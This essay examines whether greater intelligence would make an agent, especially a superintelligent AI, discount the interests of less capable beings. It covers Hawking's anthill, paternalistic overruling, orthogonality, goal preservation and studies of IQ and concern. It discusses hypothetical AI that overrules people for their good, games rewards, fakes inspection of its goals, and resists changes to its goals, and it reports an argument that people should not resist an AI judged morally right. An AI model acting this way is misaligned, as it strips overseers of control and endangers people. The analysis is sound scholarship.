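# Whether greater intelligence makes an agent treat lesser agents' interests as trivial

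## The question and its terms

Moral philosophers and researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether greater intelligence leads an agent to treat the interests of less intelligent agents as trivial. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, an animal, or possibly a software system. People mostly argue about the question using two examples. In one, builders destroy an anthill because it is in their way, with no ill will towards ants. In the other, a parent holds a protesting child still for a vaccination.

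The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session on AI, republished in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants to flood their anthill, and he urged his readers not to put humanity in the ants' position. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) makes the same point with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that ruins humanity without malice while pursuing one badly chosen objective, making paperclips.

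The vaccination analogy is kinder. A parent who understands the danger of measles has the child vaccinated even though the child objects to the needle. Similarly, an AI system might understand people's good better than they do and override their objections for their sake. The online essay *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have* presents a gentler version, in which a superintelligent system is a parent who leaves humanity, the child, room to make its own mistakes.

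In November 2026 the heads of AI companies were arguing about this as a practical matter. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that he could hardly imagine people keeping control over a system a thousand times smarter than they are. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a quarrel over ceding decisions to such systems. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

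### Four meanings of "trivial"

Builders can flood an anthill because they don't know it is there. This failure is called "not noticing" here. Telling the builders about the ants corrects it, and if they care at all, they will at least recheck their plans. Greater intelligence should make this failure rarer, since a system that understands the world better than people do is unlikely to overlook several billion of them, though it might still miss something subtle about what they need.

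The builders may instead know about the anthill but give the ants' interests no weight, without being hostile to them. This is indifference, and the paperclip maximizer is a pure case. Retellings often blur indifference with not noticing. In Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017), for instance, the engineers "don't care or even notice". The difference matters because a warning might stop builders who hadn't noticed the anthill, but it wouldn't stop builders who don't care.

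A third crew would rather not drown the ants and would move the dam if that were cheap, but it isn't, so they build. This crew gives the ants' interests some weight, but the cost of moving the dam outweighs them. Interests can be outweighed even when they count in full. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare and gives equal amounts equal importance, could accept that risk without being indifferent to people, if the AIs' welfare added up to more.

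The parent at the clinic, by contrast, overrules the child. The parent gives the child's interests full weight, perhaps more than the parent's own, but gives no weight to the child's opinion of those interests. Overruling someone for their own good is paternalism, but a wiser party may also restrain someone for the sake of others. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* raises the prospect of "ethical overlords", machines better than people at keeping to the moral high ground, which might stop people from favouring their own tribes. Such a machine would mainly protect the outsiders whom the tribe mistreats, so it would be outweighing the tribe's interests with those of the outsiders, even if the restraint felt parental to the tribe.

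Hawking's flooded anthill could equally well illustrate not noticing, indifference or outweighing. It can't illustrate overruling, because nobody floods an anthill for the good of the ants. The anthill and the vaccination therefore illustrate different claims, and someone who accepts one has no reason yet to accept the other. Elon Musk forecast that people will become "like pet Labradors", according to the Axios report quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*. His forecast is closer to the vaccination than to the anthill, because an owner looks after a Labrador without consulting it.

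The dispute that Mills reported was also about overruling. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the report's suggestion that he wanted to hand human decisions over to AI, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. In his fuller statement, which thezvi reprints, he compares government by AI with autocracy, and says it would be wrong to let autocrats rule even if they made better decisions, which he doubts. His objection would therefore stand even if the AI always judged people's interests correctly.

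### Defining the terms

People who argue about AI risk often leave their definitions unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises implicit, and a slightly larger share of their value judgements, compared with roughly 9% of their claims about present facts. Koçak and colleagues also found that opposing speakers on existential risk disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what. Clear definitions won't end that dispute, but they let a reader see which causal claim a speaker is making.

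An agent's interests are whatever makes things go better or worse for it, whether or not it can say so. A newborn, for example, has an interest in not catching measles. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go better (good experiences, satisfied desires, or things like health and friendship that count whether or not anyone wants them), and whether an ant has interests depends partly on the answer. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) objects that the interests of mankind are "neither well defined nor internally consistent", since helping one part of society often harms another. This is a fair objection to treating "humanity's best interests" as a single target for AI, but it has much less force against a definition that applies to one agent at a time. Two farmers who want the same water each have clear interests, even though those interests conflict, and a flood that destroys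 both farms is bad for both of them.

The capability gap is the difference between two agents in their ability to understand the world and achieve goals in it. Some critics doubt that any such quantity exists. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* denies that anyone can objectively measure intelligence and compare it between machines and humans, and ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* objects that the word "superintelligence" risks treating speed, recall, reasoning and sound judgement as one property that can simply increase. These critics have a point when each agent is better at different tasks, because which agent is ahead, and by how much, then depends on which tasks one counts. Their objection weakens as one agent becomes better at nearly every task, because almost any choice of tasks then ranks the two agents in the same order.

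The size of the gap is harder to measure than its direction. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, as a basis for capability thresholds alongside other tests, and that it calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity can be used to compare models with one another, but it is much less clear how it could be used to measure a model's lead over a person at planning or persuasion.

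A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* uses the term in nearly the same way, and *Superintelligence FAQ* defines it more loosely as a mind "much more intelligent than any human". *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) sets a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to surpass "the sum total of human cognitive and emotional abilities". The difference matters in a conflict with humans, because a system that beats every individual person might still lose to billions of people working together through their institutions. None of these definitions specifies the size of the gap. Hawking imagined machines further above humans than humans are above snails, and Wang's figure was a thousandfold, but there is no agreed unit for checking such claims.

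Finally, weight is how much of its other goals an agent would give up to avoid a given harm to someone else. It depends on what the agent would do, regardless of what it says or feels. A man who says every ant is precious but won't take one step to avoid an anthill gives ants no weight.

### Intelligence, power and moral status

Both pictures conflate three things that can exist separately. One is intelligence, in the sense of the capability gap. Another is power, which is what an agent's position allows it to do through its strength, money, machines, legal authority and the other agents who obey it. A brilliant prisoner has plenty of intelligence and little power. An agent can also have power without great intelligence. ITWeb warns that an unreliable AI system can do major harm if someone gives it access and authority without enough oversight.

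Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests morally ought to count for its own sake, whereas weight is how much an agent actually counts them. The paperclip maximizer gives people's interests no weight, but this does not change their moral status.

In the anthill story, the builders are cleverer than the ants and have bulldozers, and the listener already believes that ants matter very little. The listener therefore can't tell which of these facts makes the flooding seem natural. If a sleeping infant lay where the anthill was, the gap in understanding would still be enormous and the builders would still have bulldozers, yet hardly anyone would expect them to go ahead. The infant has a higher moral status than the ants, and the builders could go to prison for killing it. At the clinic, too, the parent understands far more than the child and has nearly all the power, but their moral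 status is equal.

An agent's power also needs to be distinguished from its goals. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This worry is about intelligence turning into power, and it would remain even if the system cared a great deal about people.

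### The weighing rule

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to keep these claims apart. Suppose a stronger agent has a plan that harms a weaker one, and compares it with its best plan that harms nobody. The gain B is how much more of its own goals the harmful plan achieves. The harm to the weaker party, as the stronger agent estimates it, is h. The weight w is how much of its own goals the agent would give up to prevent one unit of that harm. The penalty p is what it expects to lose through resistance, punishment or lost cooperation if it does the harm. The agent chooses the harmful plan when

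B > w × h + p

Under this rule, the agent harms the weaker party when its gain, B, exceeds the weighted harm plus the expected penalty. B is also the sparing cost, meaning how much of its own goals the agent gives up by leaving the weaker party unharmed. The rule is a way to keep track of these quantities, not a theory from the literature.

Suppose building a dam at the cheapest site would save $40,000 over the next best site but drown 10,000 ants. A builder who would pay one cent to save an ant, and who expects no penalty, puts the weighted harm (w × h) at $100 and floods the valley. The same builder would choose the other site if it cost only $50 more. A builder who would pay $5 per ant puts the weighted harm at $50,000 and chooses the other site even at the original price, but would flood the valley if $40 million were at stake. An 80% chance of a $60,000 fine, an expected penalty of $48,000,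 would make the one-cent builder spare the colony without caring about ants any more than before.

Someone who sees only the flood learns little about w. With $40,000 at stake and no penalty, they can conclude only that the builder values an ant at less than $4, which could mean $3.99 or nothing. Hawking's story includes no such figure for the stakes, so it can't show that the builders are indifferent.

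The vaccination needs a different entry because the parent and child disagree about h. Say the child counts the needle as 5 units of harm. The parent counts the same 5, subtracts 50 for the disease avoided, and gets −45, a net benefit. The trip takes an afternoon that the parent values at 10, so B is −10, and p is zero. A parent with a weight of 1 compares −10 with −45 and goes to the clinic. A parent with a weight of 0.1 compares −10 with −4.5 and stays at home. Caring more about the child makes the parent more likely to overrule the child, whereas caring more about ants makes flooding them less likely. A superintelligence that cared a great deal about people could likewise be more likely to overrule them.

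The rule's inequality also has no term for deference, which means letting another agent's decision stand even when one's own estimate differs. Counting each refusal as an extra harm would misdescribe Amodei's position that self-determination should not be traded against better results.

The main suggestions about what greater intelligence would do each change a different entry, or change the same one for a different reason.

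| Suggested effect of greater intelligence | Entry it would change | Change that hurts the weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| The agent comes to care about different things | w | Falls |
| The agent ranks minds and counts lesser ones for less | w, for lesser minds | Falls as the capability gap grows |
| The agent makes larger plans | B, and often h | B grows faster than w × h |
| The agent trusts its own judgement over the weaker party's | Whose estimate of h decides | The weaker party's own estimate drops out |
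| The weaker party can't judge or express what it wants | Accuracy of h | The agent's estimate comes out too low |
| The agent no longer needs to bargain | p | Falls towards zero |

Evidence for one row is not evidence for another. Greater intelligence may also reduce harm, because a better planner may find a harmless plan that is almost as good as the harmful one, which shrinks B, and a better observer makes fewer mistakes about h.

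If p falls to zero, only w protects the weaker party from a plan that would benefit the stronger one, and if w is also zero, the smallest benefit is enough for the stronger party to go ahead. Hawking thought that a designed AI "can in principle have any drives or goals". The general form of this claim is the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a very intelligent agent's w could be zero or any positive number.

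## Does intelligence change what an agent cares about?

The orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt that the weight an agent gives to others, the w in the weighing rule, changes with its intelligence. Hopeful and fearful predictions about superintelligence often assume that it does. Hopeful people expect a wiser mind to be kinder, while fearful people expect it to give humans no more weight than we give ants.

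### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

A chess program illustrates how a system's goal can change while its intelligence stays the same. The program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move with the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program searches just as deeply and quickly but finds moves that lose, because only the scoring favoured winning.

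Bostrom mentions some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and defends a restricted version: highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent couldn't function if its goal was so complex that checking it took twenty years. These exceptions don't imply that a superintelligence must care about people, because "make paperclips" is a simple goal that doesn't refer to intelligence.

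Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. The belief that a bridge is about to collapse will keep someone off it only if she wants to live. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact about human suffering and still have no motive to prevent it. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even have an architecture so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

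Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the richer sense that some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. If "rational" is defined to include having good values, a fully rational superintelligence would be good, but we still wouldn't know whether a particular machine is fully rational.

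Armstrong defends his version by describing what its opponents must believe. Someone who thinks no highly intelligent agent could have a given goal, such as making paperclips, must also think that a rich society with a million years and every resource would fail to design such an agent, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong adds that they must also think a society strongly motivated to make paperclips would fail, since a society can itself count as an intelligent system. This last example is weaker because a society might make paperclips only to avoid being destroyed by someone who threatened it, in which case paperclips aren't its final goal. The design example doesn't have this problem, and an opponent would need to explain why the engineers would always fail.

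### What is possible and what is likely

Which agents could exist is a separate question from which agents people will build. A car can have a powerful engine and no airbags, and engine power does nothing to produce airbags. Powerful cars may still tend to have more airbags, because the manufacturers who fit expensive engines also fit expensive safety equipment. Someone who knew only a car's horsepower could then guess better than chance whether it had airbags, but would guess wrong when a manufacturer had left them out to cut costs.

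In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett accept that among the AI systems now in use, more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better, and they attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety training. As they say, this correlation is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But a page later they write that knowing how intelligent an AI is should tell us nothing about its goals, which doesn't follow. If developers usually give their most capable models the most safety training, then capability is some evidence about a model's goals, or at least about its behaviour, even though capability doesn't cause them.

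The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely they are, so it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would probably be indifferent to us, although some people treat it that way. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) describes a talk in which the researcher Joshua Fox argued that most complex goals would be incompatible with human welfare, because humans can survive in only a narrow set of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms. This would be alarming if developers picked goals at random, but as Armstrong notes, a team building an AI aims at a small region in the space of goals. The team may miss, and Bostrom warned in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. The likelihood of a miss depends on the team's methods, so we can't work it out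 by counting possible goals.

### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways a highly intelligent AI might come to treat people well. It might benefit from doing so, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none of these is both sufficient and likely unless somebody designs for it.

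Good behaviour is often in an agent's own interest. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer loses the next sale, and a clever shopkeeper sees this sooner than a stupid one. In *Benevolence*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong that cites the 2010 paper, JoshuaFox objects that this incentive works only between agents of roughly equal power. An AI far more intelligent than people would have little to hope for or fear from them. In the weighing rule, this incentive raises the penalty p but leaves w unchanged.

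Fox's talk used people's treatment of horses to illustrate how little incentives protect the weak. Cannon replied that the animal rights movement is gaining influence, so the picture may be too dark. But the movement grew because people who already cared about animals campaigned for them, not because the horses bargained for better treatment. It is encouraging evidence that humans can give weight to creatures that can't repay them, but it doesn't show that incentives protect the weak.

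People prefer to deal with someone who would keep a promise even when they could gain by breaking it, so a clever agent has a reason to become that sort of agent rather than just calculate when to behave well. Bostrom describes how software might do this by making it one of its final goals to honour its commitments, and letting others inspect its workings to confirm the change. This would change what the agent cares about, and the change might well outlast the bargaining that led to it. But it requires that people can read the system's goals reliably and that the system needs people at the time. A system that expected to stop needing people soon, or that could fake the inspection, would have much less reason to make the change. The promise also need not cover human welfare in general, so a system could keep every commitment scrupulously without caring about the people it made them to.

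The remaining possibility is that the agent's values change. People who start being kind for the sake of their reputation sometimes come to care about kindness itself, a shift that the wiki entry says Immanuel Kant described. According to the entry, such a shift is unlikely in a powerful AI, for a reason Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers modifying itself to value people as well. It has to judge the modification by its current goal. The modified machine would use some of its steel for hospital beds and make fewer paperclips, so the current machine rejects the modification, even if it understands that the modified machine would be glad of the change.

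Cannon isn't convinced, because human minds and even ordinary programs contain competing goals that shift with the context. He also doubts that an inflexible mind would deserve to be called superintelligent. Some of this flexibility doesn't count against Bostrom's argument, which covers only final goals. Bostrom expects agents to revise their subgoals all the time. But his argument assumes that the agent knows what its final goals are, and he suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what they value. A machine with muddled goals might also drift, either towards concern for people or away from it.

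Cannon also asks whether a machine could succeed at winning chess games or curing cancer if it destroyed the setting in which those goals make sense. Perhaps it couldn't, but it would need to preserve fairly little of that setting. Chess needs only a board and an opponent, and a machine told to reduce the number of cancer cases to zero could do so by killing all the patients.

### If there are moral truths

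Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. Someone who agrees can argue that a superintelligence would be good because it would know better. Philosophers have made this argument precise with three premises: there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion (moral realism), a sufficiently good reasoner can discover them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). The argument concludes that a superintelligence, which reasons better than any human, would discover what it ought to do and be motivated to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung credits this formulation to Olle Häggström, who published it in 2018.

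A better mathematician can prove more theorems, and if ethics has truths as mathematics does, it would be odd for a superintelligence to master every subject except ethics. Defenders of this view can add that moral argument has sometimes changed people's behaviour. Many people gave up defending slavery, for instance, and better reasoning may have been part of the cause. A much better reasoner might see moral mistakes in the way people live now, and correct them.

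The philosopher Alan Gewirth offered a version of the argument that doesn't need mysterious moral facts. An agent that pursues any goal must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary, because it can't act without them. Gewirth thought that it must therefore claim a right to them. If it bases this claim only on being an agent, it must grant the same right to every other agent to be consistent. Armstrong reports that András Kornai took this as a starting point for work on AI morality. The weak step is the one from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximizer needs electricity, but it can plan and act to get it without thinking that anyone owes it electricity. If it claims no right for itself, it can deny one to others without being inconsistent.

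Professional philosophers take the premises of the realist argument seriously. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same group, 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. The argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would lower the figure.

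#### Would it find them?

If there are moral truths, whether intelligence is enough to find them depends on what sort of truths they are. If they can be worked out by reasoning alone, as arithmetic can, a superintelligence is well placed to find them. But if understanding that pain is bad requires having felt pain, a system that had never felt anything might predict every human statement about pain and still not understand that it is bad. Bostrom suggests a similar possibility, that an agent could excel at reasoning about means and ends but lack a faculty it would need to comprehend moral facts fully.

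People might also not like the truths. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), an excerpt from a longer work, the philosopher David Pearce considers a superintelligence with a godlike ability to take other beings' perspectives. He denies that this ability would make it especially friendly to humans, and he sees no clear reason why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to continue to exist in their present form. A mind that took the perspective of a factory-farmed pig might well agree. Dung goes further in a footnote. He grants that a morally adequate superintelligence might bring about human extinction if that were morally good, and adds that people probably ought not to resist it in that case.

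So an agent that found the moral truth would give interests their correct weights, but it might still give human interests little weight or decide that other interests outweigh them.

#### Would it be moved by them?

Internalism, the view that moral judgement motivates the person who makes it, is supposed to explain why an agent that knows what is right would do it. Many of its defenders hold a weaker version, in which moral judgement motivates a person who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither. Many also think that other motives can defeat moral motivation. This is important under the weighing rule, because the builder who would pay one cent to save an ant is motivated to save ants but still floods the valley when the cheaper site saves him $40,000.

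Dung grants strong internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement always motivates, but argues that it offers no reassurance about how a machine will act. The usual test case is the amoralist, someone who can write excellent ethics papers and give sound moral advice but has no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people could exist but deny that they are making real moral judgements. When the amoralist says "killing is wrong", he doesn't fully mean "wrong", and is perhaps only reporting what other people call wrong. Dung applies this to a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that its announcement wasn't a sincere moral judgement.

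A machine that outperforms people at science, strategy and persuasion, but whose moral statements are insincere, would be just as dangerous whether or not it counted as a superintelligence. A defender might exclude such a machine by defining a superintelligence as better than humans at everything cognitive, including sincere moral judgement.

### Abilities that develop together

Dung reports another objection, based on how minds work rather than on metaphysics. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (a different Cannon from the one who wrote about Fox's talk) argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two ways. In their view, a machine would need broad, human-like intelligence to outwit humanity, including the ability to ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. Such a machine could notice that making paperclips without end is not worthwhile. If a machine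 has only the narrow skill of finding means to a given end, the orthogonality thesis may be true of it, but Müller and Cannon think the argument that it would escape human control then fails.

Dung replies that they confuse being able to reconsider a goal with wanting to. The paperclip maximizer may be capable of excellent moral reasoning, and may even be able to explain exactly why its life is pointless. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to revise that goal, and usually has a strong motive not to.

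People do revise their final goals, however, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would be different. His first answer is that a human's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This seems doubtful as a general account, because some people fast to death for political causes, presumably understanding what they are doing. His better answer is that machines acquire goals differently. In reinforcement learning, developers can choose to reward almost any outcome, and the system becomes better at producing whatever earns the reward. Dung cites video-game systems that learned to collect points with superhuman skill by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

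The philosopher Peter Railton makes a subtler version of the objection, based partly on evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. He suggests that a mind learns to respond to moral considerations, such as another person's distress, through the same process that teaches it to respond to evidence. If so, a system with high general intelligence would tend to acquire both abilities, and engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. In effect, Railton claims that moral concern would usually develop along with general ability unless something interfered, though he does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral.

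Dung thinks Railton makes the same mistake about abilities and goals as Müller and Cannon, but his reply fits their argument better than Railton's. The paperclip maximizer refuses to change because it already wants paperclips. Railton is discussing an earlier period, when a system's goals are still forming and it may have no settled goal to protect. If learning to understand the world and learning to care about others were entangled, ordinary training would tend to produce the caring before the system had any reason to resist it.

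Whether intelligence and final goals are linked is an empirical question, as Dung eventually acknowledges. He writes that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that certain problem-solving abilities require certain final goals. Video games are weak evidence against such a requirement, since a system can score highly without understanding anybody. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the full range of real-world abilities with any reward, and whether his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways. He also assumes that the reward fixes the goal, although a system might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. Psychopaths provide only modest support for Railton. Even if they tend to have cognitive deficits, some may be highly intelligent, and one such person is enough to show that a human brain can combine psychopathy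 with high intelligence.

### The pessimist's version of the same mistake

These replies also count against the view that intelligence destroys concern for people, because if better planning doesn't create that concern, it doesn't remove it either. Anyone who thinks a mind would care about humans when it was as clever as a human, but stop caring when it became a thousand times cleverer, has to explain what happened in between.

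Goal-content integrity, an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals, protects weaker agents if the stronger one already cares about them. Suppose a system gives full weight to people's interests and considers modifying itself to give them none. It judges the modification by what it cares about now, foresees that people would suffer, and declines. Greater intelligence would help it foresee this. Bostrom lists some situations in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose, and one of them is a possible exception here. An agent might delete part of its goals to save storage if that part were very unlikely ever to affect a decision. Concern for people hardly meets this condition while billions of them live where the system operates.

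By the same reasoning, a machine that never cared about people (w = 0) will continue not to care, and it becomes more dangerous as its plans improve. The argument also assumes that the agent stays in control of its own goals. Developers who retrain a system to make it more capable could accidentally damage its concern for people, but the cause would be the retraining rather than the system's greater intelligence.

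Knowledge can change how an agent behaves without changing the weight w it gives to others' interests, though this is easy to mistake for a change in values. Suppose an angler cares about animal pain but believes that fish feel none. He estimates the harm, h, as zero and fishes without qualms. If he becomes convinced that hooked fish suffer, he may stop, even though his w is the same. A more intelligent agent with some concern for others should find more of these mistakes. It might also learn that something it had worked hard to protect could not be harmed at all. An agent with no concern for others would learn the same facts and behave as it did before.

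### Intelligence and concern among people

Armstrong opens his paper with a list of scientists that includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime programme of lethal experiments on prisoners. The list shows that great intelligence can coexist with almost any moral character. Because Armstrong chose the names for their variety, large samples are needed to determine whether intelligence makes decency more common.

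*IQ in Childhood and Vegetarianism in Adulthood* (Gale, Deary, Schoon and colleagues, 2007) is one of the few large studies to link intelligence with the treatment of less intelligent creatures. It used a British cohort of 8,170 people born in 1970, who had their IQ tested at age 10 and were asked at age 30 whether they were vegetarian. Of these, 366 (4.5%) said they were, although about a third of them also said they ate fish or chicken. Each additional standard deviation of childhood IQ, about 15 points, was associated with 38% higher odds of being vegetarian, or 20% higher after adjustment for sex, social class and qualifications.

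These percentages amount to a small absolute difference. A 20% increase in the odds raises the share of vegetarians from 4.5% to about 5.4%, and nearly all the most intelligent people in the cohort still ate meat. People also give up meat for their health or because their friends have, so the effect may not reflect concern for animals. If it does, it could come from a higher w or, as with the angler, from a better-informed estimate of h.

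Studies of cooperation give stronger results, but those results are harder to interpret as concern for others. Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. Each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. When the same two people play repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating. Jones (2008), in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?*, collected repeated games that researchers had run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test that correlates with IQ. Universities differ in many ways besides test scores, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of intelligence.

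In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos sorted participants into groups that differed in intelligence scores but were similar in other respects. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run. The difference was strong in games where players had to weigh a quick gain from cheating against later losses. Proto and colleagues also sorted people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness and trust, and found that it affected cooperation only temporarily.

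That last finding suggests that the intelligent players saw sooner that cheating would cost them money later, which means they were better at estimating p. If cooperation in these games had come mainly from caring about the other player, agreeableness should have had the lasting effect. Their partners had the same power to retaliate as they did, so we can't tell from these experiments how they would have treated someone who couldn't retaliate.

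A more direct test is whether intelligent people are less callous. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish, Katz and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. More intelligent people were very slightly less psychopathic, and intelligence accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in psychopathy. They tended to score lower on the emotional side of psychopathy, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, but higher on the interpersonal side, which includes glibness and manipulation.

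Among people, then, intelligence is at most weakly associated with greater concern, and these studies show no sign that it makes people more callous. It would be rash to apply either result to machines, because everyone studied was human. Nearly all of them grew up among people who rewarded kindness and punished cruelty, and nearly all had inherited some capacity for sympathy and guilt. Intelligence may help such people act on feelings they already have. It may also go with a more fortunate childhood, as the weaker association with vegetarianism after adjustment suggests. Bostrom similarly notes that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains are nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds.

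People fifteen IQ points apart can still talk, trade and argue with one another. A trend measured over a few steps of that size is also a poor guide to a system far beyond the human range, even one that resembled humans in every other way. Present-day AI systems, though, learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they may pick up some human moral habits that Bostrom's sand-counter would lack. We need experiments, rather than the correlation between IQ and diet in Britain, to find out how these systems behave.

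### What people expect of an intelligent machine

People seem to expect machines to become more moral as they become more intelligent. Myers and Everett tested for this expectation in nine preregistered studies, published in 2026. The participants in the five main studies were British. Myers and Everett report a total sample of 3,895, but the sample sizes they list for the separate studies add up to 3,913.

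In one study, 695 people read about a man named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI, and were told that experts had rated the agent very low or extremely high in either intelligence or morality. Among readers told only about intelligence, those who read about a highly intelligent agent also rated it as more moral. Intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in morality ratings that other factors left unexplained. In a follow-up with 739 people, a pill raised Tom's intelligence from very low to superhuman, or a technical breakthrough did the same for OmegaAI. Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and OmegaAI's rose by about 0.9 points more than Tom's.

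These readers might have meant only that a smarter machine would understand morality better, which is reasonable to expect. Myers and Everett therefore told participants in later studies to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing norms and predicting harm, and about moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to avoid causing harm. Greater intelligence raised ratings of both, though it raised competence more. In a study of 362 people, the boost in intelligence raised OmegaAI's perceived moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations and Tom's by 0.56.

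In the last study, 365 people stated directly how they thought the boost would change the agent. They expected moral motivation to increase by similar amounts in the machine, OmegaAI (0.92 standard deviations), and the human, Tom (0.89). They expected OmegaAI to become more trustworthy, but also more dangerous. Both can be true because a trustworthy agent that becomes far more capable can do more damage if the trust is misplaced. However, one of the earlier experiments found that OmegaAI's perceived danger fell slightly after the boost.

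The participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except that it was intelligent, so they may have assumed that its other qualities were good too. But Myers and Everett cite work by Koverola and colleagues (2022) in which people associated superhuman mental ability gained through brain enhancement with immorality. Some participants may also have been thinking of the AI products they use, where more capable models do tend to follow human moral norms more closely. Their guess would then be roughly right for those products, but wrong for a capable model released without safety training.

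## Do more capable minds count for more?

An agent can care a great deal about others and still care less about simple minds than about sophisticated ones. A man who would run into traffic to save a stranger's child may also set mousetraps, and he might say the difference is that a child has a richer mind than a mouse. A superintelligence with the same principle could reserve that level of concern for other machines. If the principle ties w, the weight given to a lesser agent's interests, to the capability gap, then w falls as the gap grows. People's interests would count for less as the superintelligence became more intelligent, even if its goals stayed the same.

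### Equal consideration and graded status

The philosopher Peter Singer rejects this principle. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he argued that like interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a mouse and a child feel equally intense pain for equally long, the mouse's pain is just as bad as the child's.

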